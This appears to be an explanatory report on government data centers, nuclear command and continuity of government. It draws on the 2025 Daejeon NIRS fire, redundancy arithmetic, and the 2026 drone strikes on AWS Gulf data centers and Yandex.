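# Government data centers, continuity of command and the placing of AI systems inside them

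## Command, continuity of government and the data centers behind them

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses servers, storage and network equipment along with the power and cooling they need. Governments now keep in data centers most of what they once kept in filing rooms, registries and telephone exchanges. Armed forces use them to gather warnings, track their units and pass orders. A small part of that work supports national command, which is the ability of a country's lawful leaders to learn what is happening, make decisions and get them to the people who must act on them.

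Two bodies of practice deal with that ability. Military doctrine on command and control covers how leaders direct forces, especially nuclear forces. Continuity planning covers how a government survives the loss of people, buildings or systems. Both took shape in the Cold War, long before governments began installing AI models on the networks used for command and continuity. Both now depend on computers that somebody has to house, power and repair.

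### What a government data center holds

A civilian example gives a fair idea of what government data centers hold. The National Information Resources Service (NIRS), a South Korean state agency, ran 647 government systems from its headquarters in Daejeon until a fire there in September 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Fifth-Floor Data Center at NIRS Destroyed by Fire, All Core Systems Halted* lists systems it shut down, including Onnara, on which officials draft and approve documents; the National Law Information Center, which publishes the country's statutes; and e-People, a portal for petitions and complaints. The fire also shut down the nationwide system for reporting infectious diseases. Officials' shared file storage was in the same building.

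Services like these depend on servers that the public never sees. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists database, e-mail, authentication, domain name and network time servers as typical examples. Authentication servers check that users are who they claim to be. Domain name servers turn a system's name into its network address. Time servers keep the clocks of many machines in agreement, and many security checks fail when clocks drift apart. Command depends on these servers too, because an officer whose login fails cannot read a warning, even if it is stored undamaged on a disk.

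The United States separates its "National Security Systems", which it uses for military and intelligence missions, from other federal systems. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), issued in June, President Trump required their security to equal or exceed the standard for the rest of the government. Civilian agencies own or operate some of these systems, and the White House acknowledged that military and intelligence missions often rely on them. It also told every agency to keep an annual inventory and set up a working group to settle which civilian systems belong in the category, which suggests that the agencies did not always agree.

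The same memorandum called for a report on cloud computing for civilian agencies at the Secret and Top Secret levels. Officials had to coordinate that report with a plan for advanced computing under a companion memorandum on AI, so housing secret data and housing AI models have become one planning problem. The Daejeon fire is evidence about ordinary administration, and the Korean figures may not hold for classified networks (separate government networks for secret data), which have their own equipment and rules.

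### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations. In the United States, that authority belongs to the President. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which the President exercises it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) takes both definitions from Pentagon and Air Force doctrine and describes NC2 as the ways and NC3 as the means. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes that people often confuse the two. But a president cut off from all communications would still hold the authority to command nuclear forces, with no NC3 through which to use it.

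NC2 has five functions, and each draws on different data. Shanahan defines the functions but gives no timetable for the data behind them, so the last two columns of the table are rough inferences from the nature of the work.

| Function | What it covers, after Shanahan | Data it would draw on (inferred) | How soon a gap would hurt (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces and weapons | Personnel, maintenance and supply records | Days to weeks |
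| Planning | Developing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Stored plans, data on forces and possible targets | Weeks in peacetime, hours in a crisis |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events | Sensor warnings, force status, intelligence reports | Minutes for warning of attack, hours for most of the rest |
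| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting on the use of nuclear weapons | Conference links, the assessed warning, the available options | Minutes to weeks, depending on the crisis |
| Force direction | Implementing decisions to execute, terminate, destroy or disable | Message routing, authentication of orders | Minutes once a leader has decided |

The widest range in the table is for decision-making, and it comes from Shanahan's own account. In doctrine, a head of state's decision comes at the end of a long process that involves many interdependent systems, unlike the single dramatic choice of the popular picture. Leaders may have only minutes under launch on warning, where a country fires before incoming missiles land and relies on its sensors to show that they are coming. In other crises they may have days or weeks. The same planning database could therefore be central in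 one emergency and irrelevant in another because nobody has time to consult it.

Slow data can also become urgent if it is missing for long enough. A maintenance record that is missing for a day does little harm. After a month without any maintenance records, commanders would find it hard to know which weapons and crews were fit for duty, and problems in force management would have begun to affect everything else in the table.

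Ranking work by how much delay it can tolerate comes from general continuity planning. The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2023), the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) planning rules for the executive branch, gives priority to functions that tolerate little or no downtime when resources run short, and organizations defer the others. NIST applies the same idea to computer systems. It advises agencies to consider mirrored data and fully duplicated systems at other sites where availability matters most, and cheaper arrangements where users can wait. Work that command needs within minutes can't wait for repairs, so a system that can do it must already be running somewhere.

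*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) rests on an "always/never" rule. Positive control means that nuclear weapons can always be used exactly as ordered, and negative control means that nobody can ever use them without explicit presidential authorization. In a data center, positive control depends heavily on availability, which NIST defines for all federal systems as timely and reliable access to information. Negative control depends more on integrity, which means guarding information against improper change and establishing that it is authentic.

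A system can therefore fail commanders even when its status indicators show no fault. Hays recounts two cases in which the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the US-Canadian organization that watches for missile attack, promptly received data that was wrong. In 1979 an error with a training tape produced a false warning of a Soviet strike, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another. Both warnings put nuclear forces on higher alert.

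Hays also gives a list of five functions, from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and readers who meet "the five functions" elsewhere should check which list the writer means. The review's list describes NC3, the apparatus:

- detection, warning and attack characterization
- adaptive nuclear planning
- conferencing for presidential decisions
- receipt and execution of presidential orders
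- management and direction of nuclear forces

It overlaps with most of the NC2 list but puts more weight on the equipment's sensing and connecting functions, and less on training and upkeep.

Neither list covers a fixed set of machines. By Shanahan's count, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and he argues that even the fullest official descriptions leave out a far larger number of non-nuclear networks and sensors that feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise. He writes that the line between nuclear and non-nuclear systems is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states. It is therefore hard to say which data centers support nuclear command. A center that handles ordinary military intelligence may supply some of the information a president acts on, even though no one would call it an NC3 facility.

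NC3 is part of what US doctrine calls the National Leadership Command Capability. Shanahan divides this capability into three mission areas: communications for the President and other senior leaders, NC3 itself, and continuity of operations and of government. They belong together because a nuclear order requires all three. There must be a lawful president (continuity), the president must be able to reach advisers and commanders (senior-leader communications), and the order must reach the forces and prove genuine when it arrives (NC3).

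### Continuity of government and its neighbours

Continuity of government is the set of arrangements that preserve lawful authority and essential functions when leaders, buildings or systems are lost. Much of its urgency came from the Cold War, when American planners feared a "decapitation" strike that would kill the leadership before it could respond. Hays describes how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, ran unannounced evacuation exercises at Carter's request, which exposed serious shortfalls in getting leaders out and in the procedures that were supposed to follow. A 1980 presidential directive then called for leadership and command links that could last through a long conflict.

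Three other terms sit close to continuity of government, and people confuse them. The differences lie in what each sets out to save.

*Continuity of operations* concerns a single organization. For example, a department might lose its headquarters to a flood and carry on its essential work from another building. NIST describes the standard plan as restoring essential functions at an alternate site and performing them there for up to 30 days before returning to normal.

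As FEMA uses the term, *continuity of government* concerns whether a whole branch, executive, legislative or judicial, can still govern, while continuity of operations concerns whether a single department can do its job. The formal definitions, which FEMA quotes from a 2016 presidential directive, also assume different circumstances. Continuity of operations is for a "disruption of normal operations", and continuity of government is for a "catastrophic emergency". *Enduring constitutional government* is broader than both and refers to the joint effort of all three branches to preserve the constitutional order, including orderly succession.

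In NIST's usage, a *disaster recovery* plan is for restoring systems, applications or a computer facility at another site after a major disruption, usually a physical one, that prevents access to the original site. A related document, the information system contingency plan, gives the steps for restoring a particular system, whatever its location. Disaster recovery often has to support continuity of operations, but it does not settle who is entitled to give orders.

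These definitions may change. In a March 2025 executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, President Trump gave officials 180 days to review all national continuity policies, including a National Continuity Policy that his predecessor had signed the day before leaving office. He also asked for changes to the government's tiers of "essential functions", which he considered too complicated. FEMA's 2023 text predates both the order and that policy. Any new definitions will still need to distinguish an agency's work from the survival of the government and from the repair of its machines.

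### What continuity facilities are for

The most familiar part of continuity planning is the alternate site, whose first purpose is to give leaders and staff somewhere to work when they cannot use their usual workplace. FEMA requires organizations to choose sites that the same event is unlikely to affect. An alternate site may be fixed, mobile or transportable, and the term also covers places from which staff work remotely. Staff must have the equipment, software and data for their essential functions there, and must be able to keep using them until the organization moves into a repaired or new building.

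The second purpose is to preserve a chain of lawful authority, and a building helps with this only if the right people are in or near it. FEMA distinguishes relocation from devolution. In relocation, an emergency group travels from the damaged headquarters to the alternate site and continues its own work. In devolution, the organization transfers its legal authority and responsibility to other staff, already stationed far away, because the headquarters staff cannot act. The counterpart of devolution for an individual leader is the "out of area successor", someone with decision-making authority who works at a distance from headquarters and from the other people in the line of succession. Orders of succession establish who takes over, and delegations of authority establish what that person may decide.

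The third purpose is to keep communications and data available if the primary site is lost. FEMA recommends planning communications in four steps, called primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. Staff work down the list until they make contact, perhaps from an ordinary network to a mobile telephone, then a satellite telephone, then a mobile radio. Each step tends to be slower or less convenient than the one before. FEMA also asks organizations to keep several copies of essential records in several places, and insists that planners treat the loss of equipment separately from the loss of the information stored on it. The distinction matters because an agency can buy new servers but can't recover a record that has no surviving copy.

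According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Continuity Policy*, the 2007 policy stressed dispersing leaders, staff and infrastructure to alternate facilities. Newer doctrine goes further because it no longer assumes a warning will leave time to travel. FEMA still regards relocation as useful when time allows, but encourages organizations to spread their daily work across distant sites so that part of it is always going on elsewhere. Where an operation cannot be moved or duplicated, FEMA suggests strengthening the existing site. It also acknowledges that spreading work out may transfer some of the risk to other places.

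### Leaders without data, and data without leaders

The Daejeon fire is a good test of these distinctions because South Korea lost a great deal of data while its leadership remained in place. The fire broke out on Friday, 26 September 2025, during maintenance in a server room. President Lee Jae-myung was in office throughout and apologised to the public. The government had restored 62 of the 647 affected systems by the following Monday, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korea faces digital firestorm after data centre blaze*, and only 110 by the morning of 2 October, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. Officials first estimated that the 96 systems damaged directly by the fire would take two weeks to recover. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025), in the Korea Herald, reported that the estimate had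 grown to as much as a month.

By the American definitions, continuity of government held, because nobody doubted who was president or whether his orders were lawful. Continuity of operations suffered badly at many agencies, and the immediate reason was inadequate disaster recovery. Only 28 of the 647 systems had server-level recovery arrangements, according to figures the agency gave a member of parliament, reported in Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*.

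More of the damaged systems apparently had backups than had machines ready to run them. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reported that 95 of the 96 damaged systems had backups. The exception was G-Drive, the officials' file storage, which lost 858 terabytes. These are early press figures and may have changed as recovery went on. Even so, they show why a backup should not count as continuity, since a service whose data is safe still stays down until there are machines to run it.

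South Korea could absorb the outage because most of the affected work could wait, or because people could do some of it by hand. NIST accepts manual work as a stopgap, typically only for short disruptions. If the lost systems had carried missile warnings or authenticated orders, the legal position would have been the same, with an undisputed president in office, but a month's recovery time would have been useless in a crisis that lasted half an hour. The president might still have reached commanders on a fallback line and given an instruction by voice. But the president could not have consulted an assessment that no longer existed, and the commanders would have needed a surviving way to verify the voice. The distinction between continuity of government and disaster recovery is clear in law, but it loses much of its practical value as the time available shrinks.

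In the reverse case, which has to be hypothetical, an attack or accident kills or cuts off the senior leaders of a government while its data centers run on undamaged. No system is down, so there is nothing for disaster recovery to restore. Messages still arrive and the warning picture is complete. Yet the government cannot make any decision that the law reserves to a particular office until someone lawfully fills that office. For nuclear weapons, the negative half of the always/never rule holds, because without a president nobody has permission to use them, however complete the data is, but the positive half fails until there is a successor.

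To fill the gap, the order of succession has to identify someone who is alive and reachable, and that person has to know that the authority has passed to them. For lesser offices, a delegation has to cover the decision at hand. The authentication servers will keep accepting the previous office-holders' credentials until an administrator reconfigures the servers. A lawful successor without working credentials would have the right to command but no access to the systems. Someone has to arrange those credentials in advance, put them where the successor will be, and test them in the exercises that FEMA already expects organizations to hold.

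## When a data center is a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose loss alone stops a whole function. A data center is a single point of failure if nothing else can take over its work in time. So is a cable with no backup, or a person, such as the only administrator who knows a password.

Whether a data center is a single point of failure depends on the function it supports and how long that function can be interrupted. If a ministry can rebuild a service elsewhere in three days, its data center is not a single point of failure for a pension that it pays once a month. The same building with the same three-day plan would be one for missile warnings.

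A system may fail to respond to its users for several reasons. If officers at a headquarters must log in to read warnings, and a single server checks every login, that server is a single point of failure because no one can log in when it is down.

A *bottleneck* limits how fast everything else can work. If the server can check 50 logins a minute and 1,000 officers try to log in at the start of a crisis, the last of them waits 20 minutes. The server is working as designed and the queue will clear by itself, but if a decision is due in 15 minutes, the delay is as bad as a breakdown.

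In a *cascading failure*, the loss of one component brings down the next. Say the headquarters buys a second login server and splits the traffic between the two. If one breaks, all the traffic moves to the other, which also fails unless it has enough spare capacity to carry the full load.

In a *common-cause failure*, one event or defect disables several supposedly independent components together. Two login servers, for example, might depend on the same security certificate and reject everyone once it expires. Spare capacity would not help, because the failure does not depend on load. A second server helps only if it does not share whatever disabled the first, which might be its software, its power supply or the room it stands in. Anything both servers depend on is itself a single point of failure, and it may not appear on anyone's list of equipment.

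### The arithmetic of a second site

If a hypothetical data center is unavailable 1% of the time, its users lose service for 87.6 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Suppose a second site is equally unreliable, can do all the same work and fails independently of the first. Both sites are then down at once 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 0.9 hours a year.

That result depends almost entirely on the word "independently". Suppose instead that a tenth of each site's downtime has a cause that disables both. This shared part is 0.1 × 0.01, and it counts in full. The rest of the downtime, 0.9 × 0.01 at each site, overlaps only by chance. The two sites are then down together for

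(0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001081

of the year, which is about 0.108%, or 9.5 hours. Two sites are still much better than one, but the joint downtime is nearly eleven times what it was under full independence. All but about 40 minutes of it comes from the shared cause.

The same method gives a few other cases.

| Arrangement | Time without service | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1% | 87.6 |
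| Two independent sites | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two sites, a tenth of downtime shared | 0.108% | 9.5 |
| Three sites, a tenth of downtime shared by all | 0.100% | 8.8 |
| Two sites, a hundredth of downtime shared | 0.020% | 1.7 |
| Two independent sites, but the switch to the second fails one time in ten | 0.109% | 9.5 |

Adding a third site that shares the same weakness prevents only about 40 minutes of downtime a year. Removing most of the shared weakness from the two existing sites prevents nearly eight hours, and may well cost less than another building. The last row assumes that a failed switch leaves users without service until the first site recovers. On that assumption, an unreliable switch causes about as much downtime as the shared weakness.

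These averages have two weaknesses. The share of downtime with a common cause is hard to measure because an operator may go decades without seeing such an outage. An average also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A system that is down 1% of the time could be down for 14 minutes every day or for three and a half days in a row once a year, and a command system might survive the first pattern but be useless under the second.

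### What makes a second site useful

A second site is useful only if its data is current. NIRS, the South Korean agency whose Daejeon center burned, told Asia Business Daily that it copied more than 60% of its major systems' data online every day and offline at the end of each month. With a daily copy, a fire can destroy up to a day of records. Clerks can usually re-enter a day of permit applications, but a day-old report of where forces are could badly mislead a commander.

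The second site must also be able to run the software. Korean officials distinguish two kinds of disaster recovery. With server recovery, a standby server starts as soon as the main one fails. Storage recovery only copies the data, so engineers still have to find machines and set them up. The most demanding arrangement is "active-active". The Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed* describes it as two centers that operate at the same time and constantly exchange data, so that either can carry on alone. Even then, operators have to test the arrangement by switching over for real, because otherwise they will probably discover expired passwords and mismatched software versions during an emergency.

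Finally, the second site must not share the first site's weaknesses. Two buildings in different cities can still depend on one software supplier, one maintenance contractor, one administrator's account or one AI model. They can also share a flawed management rule. State auditors found that failure rates at NIRS rose significantly once equipment had been in use for four to seven years, yet the agency applied lifetimes of six to nine years to all equipment, Lee reported in the Korea Herald. Such a rule would let equipment age at every site it covered. The auditors reached their finding before the fire and did not offer it as a cause.

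Keeping the data at two sites current also makes the sites less independent. If they copy every change to each other within a second, a mistaken deletion or a corrupted record reaches both just as quickly. An operator who wants protection against both fire and bad data needs the live copy and an older one stored separately.

### The Daejeon fire

NIRS kept about 1,600 government systems at three sites, in Daejeon, Gwangju and Daegu, with more than a third of them at Daejeon. The computer rooms there also held lithium-ion backup batteries to keep the servers running in a power cut, but a battery fire could disable many of them at once. After a fire at another data center, in Pangyo in 2022, the agency recognised this risk and decided to move the batteries to the basement.

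The fire began during that move. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, concluded a year later that the contractor had handed its share of the work to another company, which passed the battery work to two firms not registered for electrical construction. The auditors found that these firms worked without the manufacturer's help, did not fully cut the power to the battery racks and did not properly insulate the cable ends. They presume that sparks between two racks started the fire. *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze* (Lee, 2025) reports that the batteries dated from August 2014 and were a year past their recommended life, although the ministry in charge said they had passed regular inspections.

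Thirteen workers were in the fifth-floor server room on the evening of Friday, 26 September 2025. The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center* reported that about 100 people got out safely and one worker had minor burns. Firefighters contained the flames after 10 hours and needed nearly 22 to put them out. The fire destroyed 384 batteries.

The auditors found that the center's staff did not follow their own fire manual. They did not cut the power to the computer room or hand over waterproof sheets before firefighters arrived, and they asked the firefighters not to use water. Staff had some reason to worry about water, which can ruin servers that the fire has not damaged.

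The fire directly damaged only 96 of the 647 systems that went offline. Operators shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat, so most of the systems went offline because they were in the same building as the fire.

Nearly two weeks later, the government corrected its count of affected systems from 647 to 709, as The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reported. The fire had also knocked out N-TOPS, the center's internal management system, and with it the inventory of systems. The interior minister explained that officials could make an accurate count only after they had restored N-TOPS.

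### Why other sites could not take over

At Daejeon, 28 systems had server recovery, none of them among the 96 in the burned room, and only another 19 had storage recovery. State auditors later used the corrected total of 709 systems and found that 54, or 7.6%, had disaster recovery, according to the Korean daily 세계일보's *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다*. The two counts use different totals and perhaps different definitions, but in both, more than nine in ten systems had no disaster recovery. The Gwangju and Daegu centers kept running their own services throughout but could not take over Daejeon's in real time, so most of Daejeon's services depended on a single site.

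The government had planned a backup center since 2008. The center, in Gongju, was meant to open by 2012 and keep administration running even if the Daejeon and Gwangju centers failed together. Two feasibility reviews and seven failed attempts to choose a contractor delayed construction until 2019. Builders finished it in May 2023.

In November of that year an equipment fault at NIRS stopped 189 systems. Staff had missed an alarm about the equipment for about seven hours, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection Releases Findings on 2023 National Communications Network*. The government responded by upgrading the plans for Gongju to active-active operation, which postponed the opening again. When the Daejeon center burned, 352 systems were sending backups to Gongju, but the Gongju center was still not open. Officials blamed tight budgets for the lack of full duplication.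 Waiting for a better design also left the government without a simpler standby center, which might have carried some of the most important services if it had opened in 2023.

The center had restored 193 of the 709 systems by 9 October and 357 by 17 October, three weeks after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. The last systems returned in the final days of December, and the Ministry of the Interior and Safety announced full restoration on 30 December 2025, 95 days after the fire. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a paper from South Korea's national AI strategy committee, confirms the date and the count. For the systems restored last, this one outage equaled 26 years of downtime at the 1% rate in the table.

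Part of the delay came from poor planning. The agency's 2025 manual set no target recovery times for different levels of system, so engineers began with the most badly damaged rooms rather than the services people needed first. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to return, and 10 of those took more than four.

### What people lost, and what they managed without

G-Drive, the officials' file storage, had no backup because, according to Asia Business Daily, it was too large and slow to copy elsewhere. Reports disagree about how many people lost files. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* says 125,000 officials used the drive, while Lee (2025), in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*, says about 750,000 people lost files. Asia Business Daily's figure of about 191,000 officials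 in 74 agencies is the best of the three because it comes with a count of agencies. The other two may count something else, such as regular users or everyone entitled to an account, but no published audit figure resolves the disagreement.

The failure also spread to organizations that had no servers in Daejeon. Banks rely on government systems to verify customers' identities, and they reported trouble opening accounts by mobile phone and issuing digital certificates, even though their own machines were working. The emergency-call system for fire and ambulance services was also offline.

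Officials also lost their e-mail and used private messaging services until it returned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

Disease reporting continued while the nationwide reporting system was down. The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency moved reports of the most dangerous diseases, which doctors must make immediately, to its telephone hotline. Within 24 hours, it also built online forms on a commercial cloud service for diseases with a one-day reporting deadline. Local health centers filled in the forms from faxes and phone calls, entering only the essential details. Hospitals sent their weekly figures in spreadsheets.

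The agency got its own system back on 28 October and then compared the two sets of records. For diseases with a one-day reporting deadline, the temporary forms held 3,913 cases, about 95% of the 4,098 in the official data. Some of the difference probably came from laboratory confirmations that arrived later. Daejeon was a single point of failure for the reporting software, but reporting continued because people soon took over with telephones and web forms.

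### The audit and the reforms

State auditors reported on 7 September 2026 that the fire caused about 351 billion won in damage, including social costs, compared with NIRS's estimate of about 60 billion. They also found that an official at the center had refused a National Fire Agency inspection before the fire because the server rooms were a security zone. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) dates the planned inspection to five months before the fire. 세계일보 dates it to April 2024, about 17 months before, and is more likely to be right. Fire agency data in The Asia Business Daily's *National Information Resources Daejeon Center Unable to Conduct Fire Safety Inspection* also shows that Daejeon was the only center to miss its inspection in 2024.

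The government used to rank the importance of its systems mainly by number of users. It has since switched to ranking them by their effect on people's lives, and by August 2026 it had sorted all of its roughly 15,000 systems into four grades, 김 reported in *국정자원 대전센터 2030년 폐쇄…정부 정보시스템 재해복구체계 전면 강화* after a ministry announcement on 2 October.

| Grade | Recovery target | Required practice |
|---|---|---|
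| A1 | Within 1 hour | Real switch to the recovery system every year |
| A2 | 3 to 12 hours | Real switch to the recovery system every year |
| A3 | 1 to 5 days | Start the recovery system at least once every three years |
| A4 | Within 3 weeks | None announced |

Grade A1 has 76 systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*, and each must have a second system running in a separate data center. The yearly switch is as important as the targets because it would expose an unreliable changeover like the one in the last row of the arithmetic table.

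Most of this is still a plan. Thirteen core systems at Daejeon, including the resident register and an emergency ambulance system, are due to have full recovery arrangements by mid-2027. The center's other A1 and A2 systems are due to follow by 2028, and those at Gwangju and Daegu by 2030. Until then, a second disaster at Daejeon would probably stop many important services again, although more of their data should survive.

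NIRS finished separating the Daejeon batteries from the computers in January 2026, and the government intends to close the center by 2030. Officials checked 1,459 public computing facilities nationwide and found 56 where the lithium batteries were not properly separated.

Cost was the usual excuse for the missing duplicates. For 2026, the National Assembly approved about 343 billion won to improve disaster recovery and begin moving systems out of Daejeon, which is close to the auditors' estimate of what the fire cost. The comparison is rough, since the spending will continue for years and will not prevent every outage, but it makes the earlier savings look small.

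### What carries over to command

The Korean recovery figures come from civil systems and cannot be applied to command networks, because public documents do not show how many sites could take over a given nuclear function.

A civil agency kept fire inspectors out on security grounds, and a site with nuclear or intelligence functions has much stronger grounds for doing so. The secrecy that protects a building from enemies also hides its defects. If several sites keep outsiders away under the same rules, the same defect can persist at all of them, and people looking for shared equipment would overlook those rules. Governments can reduce the problem by giving security clearances to independent inspectors, provided that site managers cannot turn them away.

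A nuclear command system would probably face the problem of a lost inventory too. Planners at Daejeon could not say what had stopped until they had repaired the system that kept the inventory. Given the many outside networks and sensors that Shanahan describes, the operators of a nuclear command system would have an even harder time listing what they had lost. They would need to keep an inventory somewhere that doesn't depend on the network it describes.

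The improvised workarounds are less reassuring for command than they were for disease control. A health official can phone a clinic to check a doubtful case report, but an officer who receives a launch order over a private messaging service has no acceptable way to act on it, and should not have one. Command needs a fallback that staff have prepared and authenticated before the approved channel fails.

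Civilian government systems and nuclear command differ most in how quickly a failed system must recover. South Korea's reforms are ambitious by the standards of public administration, but they still allow systems in the top grade, A1, an hour to recover. Under launch on warning, a leader may have only minutes to decide, so a warning system that took the full hour could be down for the whole crisis.

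Copying a command system also carries a risk that copying a resident register does not. Each additional site that can authenticate or send an order makes a valid order more likely to get through, which serves the "always" half of the always/never rule. It is also one more place to guard against unauthorized orders, which the "never" half forbids. Two active sites that lose contact could also hold different records of which orders are in force. A warning display has fewer of these problems, so governments can copy it more freely than the systems that handle orders.

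The Daejeon fire was an accident, and the calculation for independent sites also assumes that outages happen by chance. An enemy could strike both sites on the same night, in which case the estimate of 0.9 hours of downtime a year would not apply.

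## Attacks on data centers, and whether to concentrate or disperse them

A fire is as likely to start in an unimportant building as in an important one, but an attacker picks the building whose loss would do the most damage. Suppose a government runs three data centers that carry 70%, 20% and 10% of its work. If a fire is equally likely at each, the average fire stops a third of the work. An attacker who knows the split and can hit only one building stops 70%. If the government divides the work evenly, knowing the split no longer helps the attacker, and a fire or an attack at any one building stops a third of the work.

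An attacker can also hit several buildings at once, and using different equipment at each site does not prevent this kind of common-cause failure. Attackers also come back, and a site that survived the first attack is their best remaining target. Moving work to a surviving site is therefore riskier after an attack than after a fire, when the second site is unlikely to burn next.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf centers

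The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A drone strike near a third AWS center, in Bahrain, damaged it too. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centers.

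All three were commercial centers, not government command sites, and no public evidence shows that any armed force was using them. The US military rents computing from AWS elsewhere, but *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis in Just Security, points out that American rules keep such data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorizes an exception. The most sensitive American work was probably somewhere else, though other armed forces might have used the centers.

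AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

AWS designs its cloud to avoid outages like this. Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate but within 100 km of each other. If one data center fails, others in its zone take over its work, but if several fail together, the rest may not have enough capacity. This separation protects well against a fire but not against an enemy with many drones. Abuwasel (2026) reports in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that two of the three UAE zones and one Bahrain zone were critically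 impaired at the same time.

404 Media reported that AWS told its customers to recover from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". In April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that, according to AWS, the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. Most customers in both regions had already moved, some by restoring backups and others by copying data they could still reach.

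Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain infrastructure with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that there was no independent confirmation. If the claim is true, it might help explain why AWS gave up on the data there.

### Iran's reasons, and the dispute over Bahrain

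Iranian media said the March strikes were meant to find out what role the data centers played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security says it is unclear how bombing a building would reveal that. The law of armed conflict also requires an attacker to establish that a target is military before attacking it, and to treat it as civilian if in doubt.

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from a British defense research institute, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the centers. It suggests that Iran may have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, to disrupt or learn about military computing, or to make ordinary people feel the war. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, by a doctoral researcher there, suggests more simply that Iran may have hit data centers because they were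 easy targets, being large, fragile and without air defenses of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the two Gulf countries, and the few that hit data centers were a small share of those that reached civilian targets such as airports and hotels.

That explanation is plausible for 1 March but less so for what followed, because by April Iran was apparently targeting technology companies on purpose. In late March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as potential targets, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). A drone reportedly hit an AWS center in Bahrain on 1 April.

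Sources still disagree about whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain center on the first day. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed it did, and AWS declined to comment. RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Just Security says it is unclear whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or hit some other target as intended. The Fars claim is weak evidence, because a government at war has reasons to describe accidental damage as deliberate. Attacks in later months do not settle the question either, since Iran may have changed its aims after seeing how much attention the first strikes got.

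### A bank in Tehran and a technology company in Russia

Iran's own data centers also came under attack. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a building of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran. The Jerusalem Post described it as the bank's data center and expected the damage to delay pay for the armed forces and the Revolutionary Guards, whose salaries mostly go through the bank. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reported that the missile destroyed the building, which it called a "digital security center." IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) reported that Iran's military spokesman called it a bank branch.

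It is therefore uncertain what the missile destroyed. The strike's effect is also hard to measure, because an apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank's services the day before. If the building was the payroll center, its loss would have hurt the armed forces slowly, by leaving soldiers unpaid, and would not have stopped any orders.

Ukraine's October 2026 strikes on Yandex, a Russian company that runs search, taxi, payment and cloud services, are a clearer example of an attacker hitting a set of sites one after another. Within a week, Ukrainian drones hit three of the company's six data centers, shutting down two completely and damaging the third, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. The first center hit reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models. Ukraine presented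 the campaign as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers.

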